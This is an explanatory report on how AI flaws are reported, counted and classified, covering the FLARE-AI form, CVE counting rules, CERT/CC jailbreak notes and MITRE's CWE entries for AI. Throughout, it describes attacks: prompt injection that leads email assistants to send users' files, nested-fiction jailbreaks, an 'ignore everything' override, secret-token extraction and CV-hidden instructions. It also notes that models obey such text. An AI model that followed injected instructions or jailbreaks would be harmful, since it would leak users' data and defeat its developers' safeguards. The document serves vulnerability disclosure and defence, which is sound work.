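FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is a reporting form designed to reduce how often researchers have to describe the same problem. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Those who did still had to work out which flaws each channel covered and how it categorised them.

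OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while MITRE's form for attacks on AI systems had 53. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know the model, its version, and how and where the reporter had accessed it, because the same model may be available on a website, through an API and inside another company's product. Most forms requested only the model's name or left the reporter to volunteer the rest. Only two included a question about whether the flaw was already public, which helps a recipient decide how urgent it is.

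Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared the flaw reports they received with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. Only one of the 12 systems offered guidance for reports involving child sexual abuse material, where possessing the evidence may itself be a crime.

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. The other two answers sort reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards, and determine which further questions appear. The form has up to 30 fields, six of which are required. The optional ones include steps for reproducing the flaw, the reporter's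 plans for publication, and separate ratings of harm to individuals and to society. Researchers asked for the separate ratings because subtle misinformation, for example, might do little harm to one person but a lot across a population.

The reporter can download the finished report without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers. If the reporter names a model, for instance, it suggests that model's developer. The report is in a structured format that other software can read, and FLARE-AI can convert it into the formats that different recipients use, including fields for a CVE record.

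A structured report can still be inaccurate. The paper's sample report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected model, but its description gives results for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The mismatch wouldn't matter much for delivery, since all three belong to OpenAI, but confusing models from two different companies could send a report to the wrong company.

The evidence so far that FLARE-AI works comes from early sessions where security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. The researchers identified confusing terms and asked for an "unknown" option, and Longpre and colleagues made changes. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or helps recipients deal with them faster.

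### Can anyone read all the reports?

A wide definition of a flaw will bring in more reports, and somebody has to triage them by deciding which are valid and which need attention first. Google's AI bounty, which excluded jailbreaks, received just over 140 reports in its first year. About one in six led a product team to act on the problem, similar to the rate in Google's other bounty programmes. The DEF CON panel received 200 reports in two days and sent most of them back at the first stage of review. A two-day contest is not a normal workload, but it gives some idea of what can happen when a programme accepts jailbreaks and offers money.

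FLARE-AI could make the problem worse, because one submission can go to many recipients. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that detects similar reports even when the wording differs. The sorting questions should reduce the number of reports that reach the wrong team, but they won't help much if a developer receives a thousand valid variations on one jailbreak.

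McGregor and colleagues handled the volume of reports by making quick checks first and fully reviewing only the reports that passed. They also recommend a reputation system that gives less attention to people with a record of poor reports. Requiring evidence of a systematic failure also helps, but it moves work from the developer to the reporter. An ordinary user who sees one alarming answer probably can't run the prompt hundreds of times, as a professional tester may be able to.

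Cattell and colleagues propose rerunning the reporter's samples automatically. That would save time when the behaviour is frequent, but rare behaviour may not reappear. Google's staff have sometimes failed to reproduce a problem even from a clear report with a video.

The objection is stronger against paying for every flaw than against accepting reports of them. Participants at DEF CON submitted a flood of jailbreaks after being offered $50 for each, and they could mass-produce them. A developer could accept a wide range of reports, pay only for systematic or harmful flaws, and look for patterns in the rest. This would still take staff time, and a small developer might have very little to spare.

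## When do two reports describe the same AI flaw?

A developer that receives a thousand variations on one jailbreak has to decide whether they reveal one flaw or many. The decision affects who gets paid, how many records the public sees and when the developer can consider the problem solved. CNAs can usually apply the CVE Program's rules for counting vulnerabilities if they can find the faulty code, but the rules are harder to apply to a model.

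### The independent-fix test

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (version 4.2.0, effective 25 August 2026), CNAs should assign different identifiers to vulnerabilities that are "independently fixable". According to MITRE's archived *CVE Counting Rules* (2018), two bugs pass this test if a programmer could fix one without fixing the other, even if the vendor fixes both at once. A common sign is that the bugs affect different versions of the product. If a CNA can't tell whether the bugs are independently fixable, it should assign only one identifier. It should also count conditions that depend on each other as one vulnerability, for example when a memory overflow happens only after an arithmetic error.

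Earlier, under MITRE's draft *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005), analysts split reports that differed in bug type or version and merged those that matched on both. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016) proposed replacing the bug-type test with the independent-fix test.

The independent-fix test works well on libwebp, a library that many popular applications use to display WebP images. One of its functions could write past the end of a table in memory, so a specially made image could run an attacker's code. An attacker could make any number of such images, but they would count as one vulnerability because they would all exploit the same mistake, which version 1.3.2 corrected.

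Google still gave this flaw two identifiers, first CVE-2023-4863 as a bug in its Chrome browser and then CVE-2023-5129 as a bug in the libwebp library. Salvatore (2023) told a security mailing list that the second had been rejected as a duplicate. The first record now covers the library too, according to Help Net Security's *Google “confirms” that exploited Chrome zero-day is actually in libwebp (CVE-2023-5129)* (2023). The correction mattered because many other products contained libwebp, and their users might have ignored a record that mentioned only Chrome.

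There may have been a third identifier for the same flaw. SecurityWeek's *Companies Address Impact of Exploited Libwebp Vulnerability* reports that Apple had patched CVE-2023-41064 a few days before Google updated Chrome. Researchers at the security company Rezilion argued that Apple's flaw and Chrome's were effectively the same, and Help Net Security concluded that the researchers were right. MITRE's 2018 guide allowed one identifier for each affected codebase, but today's rules allow only one when products are vulnerable because they share code.

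Programs can also share a flaw without sharing code, if they all follow the same specification. If there is no secure way to use the specification, one identifier covers all the programs. Otherwise, each vulnerable program gets its own.

Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* (2024) shows how unpredictable this can be. Two flaws in HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate, each affected many products. Rapid Reset received one identifier, but CNAs assigned dozens for CONTINUATION Flood. Yet neither flaw affected every use of the protocol, and no single fix cured either. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, considers "independently fixable" too vague to be useful. That seems too harsh because the test works well for libwebp, but the criticism is fair for flaws in a shared design.

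### Counting one attack

Suppose fifty wordings of a prompt injection can make AI email assistants send their users' files to a stranger. The attack works on models from three developers, each of which offers two versions, and ten email assistants use those models. Three of the assistants ask the user before sending anything, which stops the leak. The other seven send the files without asking. Two of those seven also let the model open any web address, which gives the attacker a second way to get the files out.

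| What a CNA counts | Identifiers | Who gets credit | What someone would repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 50 | Whoever wrote each wording | A list of blocked wordings |
| Techniques | 1 | The first person to describe the attack | Nothing in particular |
| Model versions | 6 | The first person to test each version | The model, by retraining it |
| Applications | 7 | The first person to show the leak in each assistant | The assistant, by any change that stops the leak |
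| Missing controls | 9 | Whoever found each gap | One permission or missing check |

In the independent-fix test, it makes more sense to require that a fix change whatever makes the model obey. Read literally, the test would give each wording its own record, because a developer can block one exact wording and leave the other 49 working. The number of records would then depend on how long people keep writing paraphrases, which participants at DEF CON did quickly for $50 each. Nobody can be sure in advance whether training a model to resist one wording will make it resist the rest, and a CNA that is uncertain should assign a single identifier.

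By contrast, a CNA that doesn't know whether two different products share vulnerable code should assign them different identifiers. The three developers' models probably have separate weights, though an outsider may not know whether one started as a copy of another. Either way, the CNA should treat them as three vulnerabilities. Each developer's two versions can go in the same record, although copies modified by other companies could make the list of affected models much longer.

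If the CNA treats the model as code that the assistants share, all the assistants built on that model get one identifier between them. If it treats the model as another product whose functionality the assistants use, the rule for specifications applies. Three of the assistants are safe, which suggests that there is a secure way to use these models, so under that rule the other seven should each get an identifier. This second reading seems better because each assistant's developer can add a confirmation step without waiting for the model's supplier. It also fits *CVE criteria*, a checklist from the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which is a CNA. Under that checklist, an issue is independently fixable only if a change to the affected product can address it.

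Counting missing controls divides flaws more finely, giving the two ways out of the same assistant separate records. This is the most useful unit for repair, since each record describes a change that someone can make and test. It doesn't work for a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text, where there may be no missing control to name. The model is the more natural unit in that case.

A single record for the technique would help testers who want to try the attack on a new model, but no company could close the record. It would also give all the credit to the first person to describe the attack, and none to someone who later spent a month showing that it leaks files from a bank's assistant, which the bank would urgently need to know. A database can avoid this choice by keeping records at more than one level. AVID, a volunteer-run database of AI failures, does this by separating reports from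 vulnerabilities.

Researchers sometimes mix these units. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes multiple vulnerabilities in ChatGPT that could expose private information from a user's memories and chat history, and calls them "present in the latest GPT-5 model". Memories and chat history are features of the ChatGPT application. A company that uses GPT-5 in a product without those features can't tell from that phrase whether its product has the same vulnerabilities.

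### How CERT/CC has counted

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerability reports, publishes vulnerability notes under its own numbering system. Its notes on AI have varied in what they cover under a single number.

CERT/CC's vulnerability note VU#425163, published in March 2020, covers every neural-network classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can take an input *x* and find another input *x′*, within a small distance *ε* of *x*, that the network labels differently. The second input is an adversarial example, and CERT/CC calls the flaw that allows it "a vulnerability in the algorithm". One of the note's examples is a 2019 demonstration on a closed course in which stickers on the road made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes. Three of the note's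 four authors also wrote the 2020 thought experiment about giving CVE identifiers to machine-learning flaws.

A single note is reasonable if there is no secure way to use the algorithm, and CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. But the note is so broad that it lists no affected vendors, and CERT/CC didn't notify any because the information was generic. A hospital that buys an image classifier could learn from the note that such attacks exist, but it would have to ask the supplier how the product was trained and what protects it.

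In January 2025, CERT/CC took a much narrower approach in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, which covers one jailbreak in one product. An attacker could start the jailbreak by typing prompts directly or by using ChatGPT's search function, and CERT/CC treated these as two ways to exploit the same vulnerability.

Three months later, CERT/CC counted flaws by technique. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) covers one jailbreak that places the model in nested fictional scenarios and another that asks it how it should not reply. The first affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the second affected seven of those eight. CERT/CC divided the note into two entries and credited one reporter for each. Counting by service would have produced 15 entries, most of them nearly identical.

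The list of vendors shows the drawback. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it recorded the status of almost every vendor as "Unknown". The exception was DeepSeek, which the note lists as affected by the first jailbreak in one place and "Not Affected" in another. DeepSeek had called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and hadn't claimed that the jailbreak failed. Its "Not Affected" status therefore seems to reflect a disagreement about definitions.

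CERT/CC's machine-readable version of the note is even more misleading on this point. Its only product status lists DeepSeek's products as known not to be affected by the first jailbreak, so a program that read only the status fields would find no affected products.

### How far attacks transfer

An attack transfers if it was developed against one model and also works on another. Researchers knew about this problem well before chatbots. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) reported that poisoned training examples can transfer between different learning algorithms, as adversarial examples do.

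The CERT/CC note of April 2025 is good evidence that jailbreaks transfer too, since almost the same wording worked on all eight listed services. It is weaker evidence of how often they transfer. CERT/CC gave no success rates, and the services may not represent eight independent models, because Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI models.

Later figures come from SPLX, an AI security company that tested two OpenAI models with more than 1,000 adversarial prompts. Information Security Buzz reports that without a system prompt (standing instructions from the application's developer), GPT-5 failed against 89% of the attacks and the older GPT-4o against 71%. If SPLX used the same prompts on both models, at least 60% of them must have worked on both, because the two percentages add up to 160. With a basic system prompt, the failure rates fell to 43% and 19%, low enough that the models could,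 in principle, have failed on entirely different prompts. A hardened version of GPT-4o failed on 3%.

These results come from a company that sells security products, and both models come from the same developer. Still, the results suggest that an attack can transfer easily between bare models and much less easily between the applications built on them. A reporter who has tested only the bare model shouldn't assume that every application is affected.

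Even if attacks often transfer between models, that does not make the models' flaws a single vulnerability. Two programs that independently lack the same length check get separate CVE identifiers, though both records can cite the same CWE weakness. Likewise, transfer is a better reason to give several AI flaws the same weakness type than to give them the same identifier.

### What could "fixed" mean?

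When a record lists libwebp 1.3.2 as fixed, users can expect that no image will trigger the overflow, so developers have to look beyond the image they received. CERT/CC warns in its guide to handling reports that a report often describes only one of several paths to a vulnerability. In libwebp, all the paths lead to the same faulty code, so correcting that code closes them all. An AI developer who adds a filter for the reported prompt closes one path and may leave many others open.

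A filter can fail even on a prompt it detects. When CERT/CC tested the January 2025 jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the prompt and flagged it as a violation of usage policies, then answered it anyway, according to a summary in thenote.app's *VU#733789*.

Retraining is not guaranteed to work either. In its 2020 note, CERT/CC recommended adversarial training (including adversarial examples in the training data), but only as a way to make attacks significantly harder. It also warned that some other defences, such as processing inputs before they reach the model, stop working once the attacker knows about them.

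A developer who says a model is fixed could therefore mean several things. The weakest claim is that the reported prompt no longer works, and a stronger one is that new variations fail too. If a developer tries 300 independent variations and none succeeds, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such variations would work. But this holds only for variations like the ones it tried, and an attacker will look for different ones. For the email assistant, a more useful claim is that the assistant can't send a file without the user's approval, even if the model obeys the attacker. The developer can test this without predicting every wording of the attack, although a careless user might still approve the message.

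CVE records list versions as affected, unaffected or unknown, with no status for a flaw that has only become harder to exploit. CNAs should also identify fixed versions. If an incomplete fix leaves a product insecure, the CNA may assign a new identifier or keep the old one. Keeping the old one seems better when a retrained model is still vulnerable to paraphrases of the original attack prompt, because assigning a new identifier after every round of retraining would again lead to counting prompts instead of flaws.

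The 2026 rules make it more important to describe the original flaw carefully. They drop the previous edition's exception for products that explicitly claim to detect a specific pattern. Under the new rules, CNAs should not treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A supplier could use this rule to dismiss a reworded attack that gets past its filter. But if the original record describes the model's behaviour, the reworded attack is evidence that the old vulnerability is still there, and the CNA should keep listing the model as affected.

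## Which CWE entries describe weaknesses in AI products?

A CNA picks a flaw's weakness type from CWE, and flaws with separate CVE identifiers can share a type. CWE has four entries written specifically for AI. MITRE also lists 13 general weaknesses that often turn up in AI products.

### Levels, views and mapping notes

CWE arranges weaknesses on four levels, from general to specific. According to MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, the levels differ in how many dimensions of a mistake they typically describe. These dimensions include the product's behaviour, the resource involved, the technology and the programming language.

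| Level | What an entry describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A mistake in its most abstract form | CWE-707, Improper Neutralization |
| Class | One or two dimensions, usually with no particular language or technology | CWE-77, Command Injection |
| Base | Two or three dimensions, with enough detail to suggest how to detect and prevent the mistake | CWE-78, OS Command Injection |
| Variant | Three to five dimensions, usually with a particular language or technology | CWE-95, Eval Injection |

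Neutralization means making hostile input harmless before a program acts on it, and all four examples are failures to do this. In eval injection, for instance, a program passes an attacker's text to a function that runs it as code. The PyTorch record's weakness type, CWE-502, is a base entry. An entry's parent is a more general entry that it falls under, and some entries have two parents.

A category is a group of weaknesses that share a characteristic, but it isn't itself a weakness. A view is a selection of entries for some purpose, arranged as a flat list or a tree.

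Linking a vulnerability to a CWE entry is called mapping. MITRE marks each entry as allowed, allowed with review, discouraged or prohibited for mapping. It prohibits categories and views because they don't describe root causes. Base entries are a preferred choice. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) lists the use of overly broad and discouraged entries among common mapping problems.

### The four AI-specific entries

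| Entry | Level | Parent | Published | Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039, adversarial inputs | Class | CWE-693, Protection Mechanism Failure, and CWE-697, Incorrect Comparison | March 2018 | Allowed with review |
| CWE-1426, unvalidated generative output | Base | CWE-707, Improper Neutralization | July 2024 | Discouraged |
| CWE-1427, prompt injection | Base | CWE-77, Command Injection | November 2024 | Allowed |
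| CWE-1434, inference parameters | Base | CWE-440, Expected Behavior Violation, and CWE-665, Improper Initialization | September 2025 | Allowed |

MITRE revises its entries often. The details of CWE-1426 here are from version 4.17 (April 2025), and those of CWE-1427 are from version 4.19.1 (January 2026).

### Adversarial inputs

MITRE's *CWE-1039* covers products that use machine learning or a similar mechanism to recognise complex inputs, such as images or speech, but don't properly handle inputs that someone has altered to get a wrong answer. One of its examples is a road sign that an attacker has modified so that a self-driving car misreads it. A real case is CVE-2025-26644 in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644*, a local attacker could pass as someone else by making adversarial changes to the input.

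Some of the suggested mitigations change the model, such as training it on adversarial examples or combining several models so that an attacker has to fool more than one. Others change the software around the model. A product can hand over to a person when the model's confidence is abnormally high or low. It can also give users less detailed output, which would have hindered the attack on Proofpoint's spam filter. MITRE also suggests transforming inputs before the model receives them, despite CERT/CC's earlier warning about such defences.

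Mapping to CWE-1039 requires review because it is a broad class with no base entries beneath it. MITRE tells analysts to look for the original mistake first and use this entry only if nothing else fits. MITRE is also unsure that the entry is in the right place, since mistaking a doctored image for something else might belong next to CWE-704 (incorrect type conversion).

The entry also mentions jailbreaks, but describes them as "better known as prompt injection attacks". This blurs a useful distinction between the two, because a jailbreak doesn't need an instruction hidden in data. Still, a CNA that accepts a jailbreak as a vulnerability will probably find CWE-1039 the closest of the four entries, since MITRE warns that CWE-1427 may not suit jailbreaks.

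### Prompt injection

MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the language model unable to tell that data from the developer's instructions. MITRE lists "prompt injection" as an alternate term, but notes that this term names an attack, which may exploit other weaknesses too.

One example is an imaginary program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. The user types two identifiers, and the program inserts them into the prompt. An attacker adds an instruction after the second identifier to ignore everything so far and write about parrots in the style of a pirate, and the chatbot follows the instruction. The programmer can prevent this by rejecting any input that isn't "CWE-" followed by digits.

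That fix works because a valid input has a rigid format. An email assistant has to accept whatever people write in emails, so its developer has no fixed format to check the input against. MITRE rates the effectiveness of sanitizing user input as high, which seems optimistic for free text. It also acknowledges that a model often cannot identify malicious instructions. It rates the effectiveness of separating the developer's instructions more clearly from the user's text as moderate.

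In another example, a developer puts a secret token in the system prompt of a joke-telling agent, and a user gets the agent to reveal it. MITRE first adds an instruction to refuse such requests, then suggests redesigning the agent so that the prompt doesn't need to contain the secret. The redesign is the better fix because it protects the token however the model behaves. MITRE also recommends using external monitors to check the model's output, running each test several times, and retesting whenever the model or its weights change.

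MITRE makes command injection the parent of CWE-1427 and so treats a prompt as a kind of command, much as NVIDIA does when it compares prompt injection to SQL injection. The same objection about separating commands from data applies.

MITRE allows mapping to CWE-1427 but warns that a different weakness may be the root cause if a product builds prompts from third-party sources that it should not have trusted. This can happen in indirect prompt injection, where the model reads the attacker's text in a document, web page or message. The email assistant is an example, so CWE-1427 may be the wrong entry for it, even though most people would choose it. However, MITRE tells developers in the entry's longer description to treat external sources as potentially malicious, which suggests that the entry does cover such cases. MITRE doesn't name an alternative, and a CNA could defend either choice.

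CNAs have used the entry for real products. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists CVE-2024-3303, the GitLab flaw mentioned earlier, which let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. MITRE's examples include two chains, in which an attacker exploits one weakness to reach another. In one, prompt injection makes a service fetch data from any web address the attacker chooses (CWE-918). In the other, it makes a database tool run the attacker's Python code (CWE-94). In both, an ordinary software weakness lets the attacker do something much worse than change the model's answer.

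### Unvalidated output

MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers products that don't adequately check whether a generative model's output complies with their security, content or privacy policy. MITRE's example is a web interface for ChatGPT that checked what users typed but not what the model returned. This led to cross-site scripting (CWE-79), which lets an attacker run a script in someone else's browser.

The most concrete mitigation is to run the model without special privileges, so bad output can do less damage. MITRE also suggests using tools that recognise similar meanings in different words, monitoring the output from outside, and training the model on good and bad examples.

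MITRE discouraged mapping to this entry because it might change the entry substantially as research progressed, and because people were likely to misinterpret it. The entry is only about validation, but an analyst could easily apply it to any harmful output or prompt injection, and might then miss an older and more specific mistake. For example, MITRE recommends CWE-94 if a product runs the model's output as code, and CWE-116 if the product should have encoded the output, perhaps so that a browser would display it as text instead of running it.

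MITRE compares many prompt injections to "second-order" SQL injection, in which hostile text sits harmlessly in a database until another part of the program uses it in a command. A language model can likewise pass hostile text to a component that would be vulnerable even without the model.

The entry recommends CWE-77 for most prompt injections. MITRE wrote this recommendation in July 2024, before it published CWE-1427, and it was still there in April 2025. An analyst who followed it would have chosen a broad class over the more specific CWE-1427, which MITRE also allowed.

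### Inference parameters

Inference means running a trained model. One of its parameters, temperature, controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives every possible token a score *z*, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. Two other parameters, top K and top P, limit the choice to the most probable tokens.

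MITRE's CWE-1434 covers products whose settings produce "an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs". It doesn't define an acceptable rate, so someone has to choose one for each product. The description also mentions learning rates and failure to converge, which concern training rather than inference, so the entry's scope isn't entirely clear.

In MITRE's example, a coding assistant runs at a temperature of 1.5, above its default of 1, and recommends a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker who can predict the invented name can publish a malicious package under it, and anyone who runs the assistant's code will install that package. MITRE lowers the temperature to 0.2, but warns that setting it too low could make the assistant worse at unusual problems and that finding the best value requires testing.

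Suppose the assistant is choosing between a real package name and an invented one, each a single token, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the invented name's probability to about 19%, and lowering it to 0.2 reduces that probability to about 1 in 59,000. But a lower temperature favours whichever name is already more likely. If the invented name has a probability of 60% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises it to about 88%. MITRE's other recommendation, to check independently that each package exists, is up to date and comes from a trusted party, would help in both cases.

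MITRE recommends testing settings thoroughly, monitoring the model's performance and documenting how to choose values. It allows CVE records to be mapped to the entry, but knew of no clear examples when it published the entry in version 4.18. The lack of examples doesn't show that bad settings are rare, because people who report vulnerabilities may instead describe the result, such as an attacker running code, or another weakness that the settings made worse. Outside researchers may also be unable to see the settings.

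### The 13 general weaknesses

On 30 April 2026, MITRE released CWE 4.20 with a new view, number 1448, for weaknesses related to AI products. The view contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in the catalogue. MITRE added no new weaknesses in that release, so the view only made existing ones easier to find.

The view has two categories. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* contains the four entries above. MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* contains 13 that are also common in other software:

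| Kind of mistake | Entries |
|---|---|
| Letting input or output act as commands or code | CWE-77, command injection; CWE-78, operating-system command injection; CWE-79, cross-site scripting; CWE-94, code injection; CWE-95, eval injection; CWE-116, improper encoding of output; CWE-1336, template injection |
| Mishandling files and stored data | CWE-22, path traversal; CWE-434, unrestricted upload of dangerous files; CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data |
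| Giving too much access | CWE-250, unnecessary privileges; CWE-862, missing authorization |
| Sending requests to the wrong place | CWE-918, server-side request forgery |

Path traversal means using a file path to reach files outside the intended folder. A program that unpacks downloaded models, for example, might let a malicious file overwrite something elsewhere on the machine. (Confusingly, the general category also lists CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434, which MITRE calls unique to AI in the other category. Each counts only once towards the 17.)

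These entries often point developers to a more specific fix than the AI-specific ones do, such as changing a permission or adding a check. If the email assistant has permission to forward a whole inbox when it only needs to summarise messages, CWE-250 fits well, and MITRE lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for that weakness. If the assistant never checks whether it is authorised to send a message, CWE-862 may fit better.

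MITRE says that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from common weaknesses like these, but gives no figure. It adds that AI attacks are still difficult to separate from the weaknesses behind them because much of the research has focused on attacks. MITRE considers a weakness to be insecure behaviour, whether it comes from code, configuration or data. This could include learned behaviour, but doesn't settle how to describe it.

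The view omits some weaknesses that can occur in AI products, including SQL injection (CWE-89). Cisco, whose subsidiary Robust Intelligence helped lead MITRE's AI working group, says new AI-related examples were added to the entries for path traversal, code injection and SQL injection. An analyst who finds SQL injection in an AI product should still use CWE-89.

### How a submission becomes an entry

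Anyone can suggest a weakness, for example through the CWE Content Development Repository. Members of the AI working group discuss and revise the proposed entry in meetings, and MITRE publishes it in a numbered release. MITRE's content team can edit the entry after publication.

CWE-1427 took almost 20 months to go from first submission to publication. The entry's history, reproduced by CIRCL, begins with two repository submissions about prompt injection in March and August 2023. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted a further version in June 2024, and the working group gave feedback on many parts of it. MITRE published the final entry, which includes portions of the 2023 submissions, in November 2024.

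CWE-1434 took more than 14 months to complete. Lily Wong of MITRE submitted it in June 2024, and a subgroup for new entries met regularly from February to August 2025 to refine it. By contrast, the working group wrote CWE-1426 itself in June and July 2024, and MITRE published it two weeks after its formal submission. The project's leaders, the group's co-chairs and many of its members had decided that a quick entry would be more helpful, even if they had to add to it later. As a result, MITRE immediately had to discourage people from using the entry for mapping.

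In September 2026, MITRE announced a Cross-Domain Special Interest Group to unify its earlier work on separate domains, including software, hardware and AI. Core members will meet for an hour each month, and quarterly workshops will be open to the wider CWE community.

### What CWE 5.0 changed for AI

MITRE released CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026. It contains 956 weaknesses, 12 more than version 4.20, according to MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0*. The increase doesn't mean that coverage of AI grew. The new weakness that MITRE highlighted, CWE-1461, concerns hardware designs that behave differently in simulation than after synthesis. View 1448 is still in the catalogue.

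The clearer change for AI is in how entries describe a product's life cycle. CWE previously used software phases such as implementation, which don't correspond well to how people build models. Version 5.0 can add phases specific to AI. For example, version 4.19.1 of CWE-1427 listed training a model to ignore malicious inputs under "Implementation". CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, which copies the newer data, adds the AI phase "Training". This could help a company that buys models but never trains them see which mistakes its supplier must prevent.

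MITRE hasn't applied the new phases consistently. CWE-1434 now lists "Fine-tuning (AI)" among the phases for one of its mitigations, but badly chosen training settings are still listed under "Build and Compilation", with no AI phase.

Entries can now also explicitly list their dimensions and which of these distinguish them from related entries. For instance, CWE-1427 could list technology as the dimension that distinguishes it from its parent, command injection. Someone could then search for weaknesses by technology without relying on each entry's wording.

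The new "Overlaps" relation links entries that partly cover the same topic, and MITRE expects it to be uncommon. It might suit CWE-1039 and CWE-1427, since both mention prompt injection. CWE-1434 has no "Overlaps" link in version 5.0.

MITRE also renamed categories "groupings", because people kept confusing categories with classes. Some of these changes can break tools that read CWE data, so MITRE released version 4.21 in the old format on the same day. Information that the old format can't represent will generally appear there as notes, which people can read but which may be harder to extract with software.

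## Can CWE describe a flaw in what a model has learned?

CWE entries should name mistakes, but most of the familiar terms for AI flaws, such as "data poisoning" and "jailbreak", refer to attacks. MITRE acknowledges in a "research gap" note on view 1448 that, as of version 4.20, common AI attacks were still hard to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses, even after many discussions in the AI working group.

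The difficulty also arises outside AI. MITRE's *Major Discussion Points for CWE Content*, apparently from the catalogue's early years, includes the question of whether entries describe the underlying weakness. The problem is worse for learned behaviour because there is no faulty line of code to find, so the analyst has to look for a mistake in how someone chose the data, trained the model or built the product around it.

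### From the attack to the mistake

According to MITRE's *CWE Detailed Content Submission Form*, an entry's name should ideally give the intended behaviour and the mistake, plus the affected resource and technology if they matter. MITRE's example replaces "SQL Injection" with "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command", so a programmer can see from the name what the code should have done.

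Some cases of data poisoning result from a mistake that can be named. If a developer collected training data from a site that anyone can edit and checked nothing, an entry called "Missing Verification of Training Data Source" would show the developer what to change. But if an attacker altered a few pages on a site that the developer had good reason to trust, the source would pass the check. An entry about failing to detect malicious examples would cover this case, but the developer may have no reliable way to detect them.

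A backdoor is a condition of a particular model, and whoever let it in made the mistake. A company that downloads a tampered-with copy of a respected model could have checked that the file came from the original developer, and a CWE entry about failing to make that check would be useful. An entry about inadequate testing would be less useful, because the company doesn't know what trigger to test for.

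In model extraction, an attacker trains a copy of a model on its answers. Pearce and Landers could do this to Proofpoint's spam filter because it exposed its scores, but many products contain no equivalent mistake. A translation service has to return translations, and anyone who collects enough of them can train a copy on them. The service can limit requests, but an attacker may be hard to distinguish from a heavy user.

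Jailbreaks are the hardest of these attacks to trace to a mistake. If the weakness were named "Insufficient Training to Refuse Harmful Requests", the only evidence that the training was insufficient would be that the jailbreak worked. A developer couldn't tell from the name which examples to add or when to stop adding them. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* uses "insufficient" for properties that vary on a sliding scale, where the acceptable level depends on context. It contrasts these with a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory), which is always incorrect. A model's tendency to refuse is on a sliding scale. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that problems in machine-learning models must meet thresholds of statistical validity, and someone has to choose those thresholds.

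MITRE's glossary discourages the word "insecure" in names because it doesn't identify the developer's actual error, yet MITRE named CWE-1434 "Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters". A better word is hard to find because a temperature of 1.5 might be fine for writing poems but dangerous for recommending software packages.

### Is a prompt a kind of command?

MITRE has already described prompt injection as a mistake, by calling it improper neutralization and placing it under command injection. The glossary's account of SQL injection can be used to test that comparison. A program reads some input, checks it incorrectly for dangerous characters, and puts it into a query, which it sends to a database for processing. MITRE calls the faulty check the "crossover point", because the input no longer has the property that the rest of the program depends on. A programmer can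 fix the flaw at that point.

The email assistant also reads outside text, puts it into a prompt and sends the prompt to a model. But it has no clear crossover point. Its developer expects the model not to obey the text, and no check can guarantee that the model won't obey free text.

SQL has what MITRE calls special elements, such as the quotation mark that ends a piece of text, and a program can make these harmless. Prompts can have them too, and in CWE-1427, which GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces, MITRE recommends keeping markup tags and similar syntax out of user input. But someone can ask the assistant to forward the inbox without using any special syntax. This may be why CWE-1427's name refers to neutralizing "input", whereas its parent's name refers to "special elements".

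In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, in which David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it implies that prompt injection has a similar fix. A programmer can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that the database never treats a value as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. If a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview, a model that screens CVs may follow it. Developers can train the model to prioritise their instructions, mark the CV as data or try to detect attacks, but David C points out that all these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself doesn't make.

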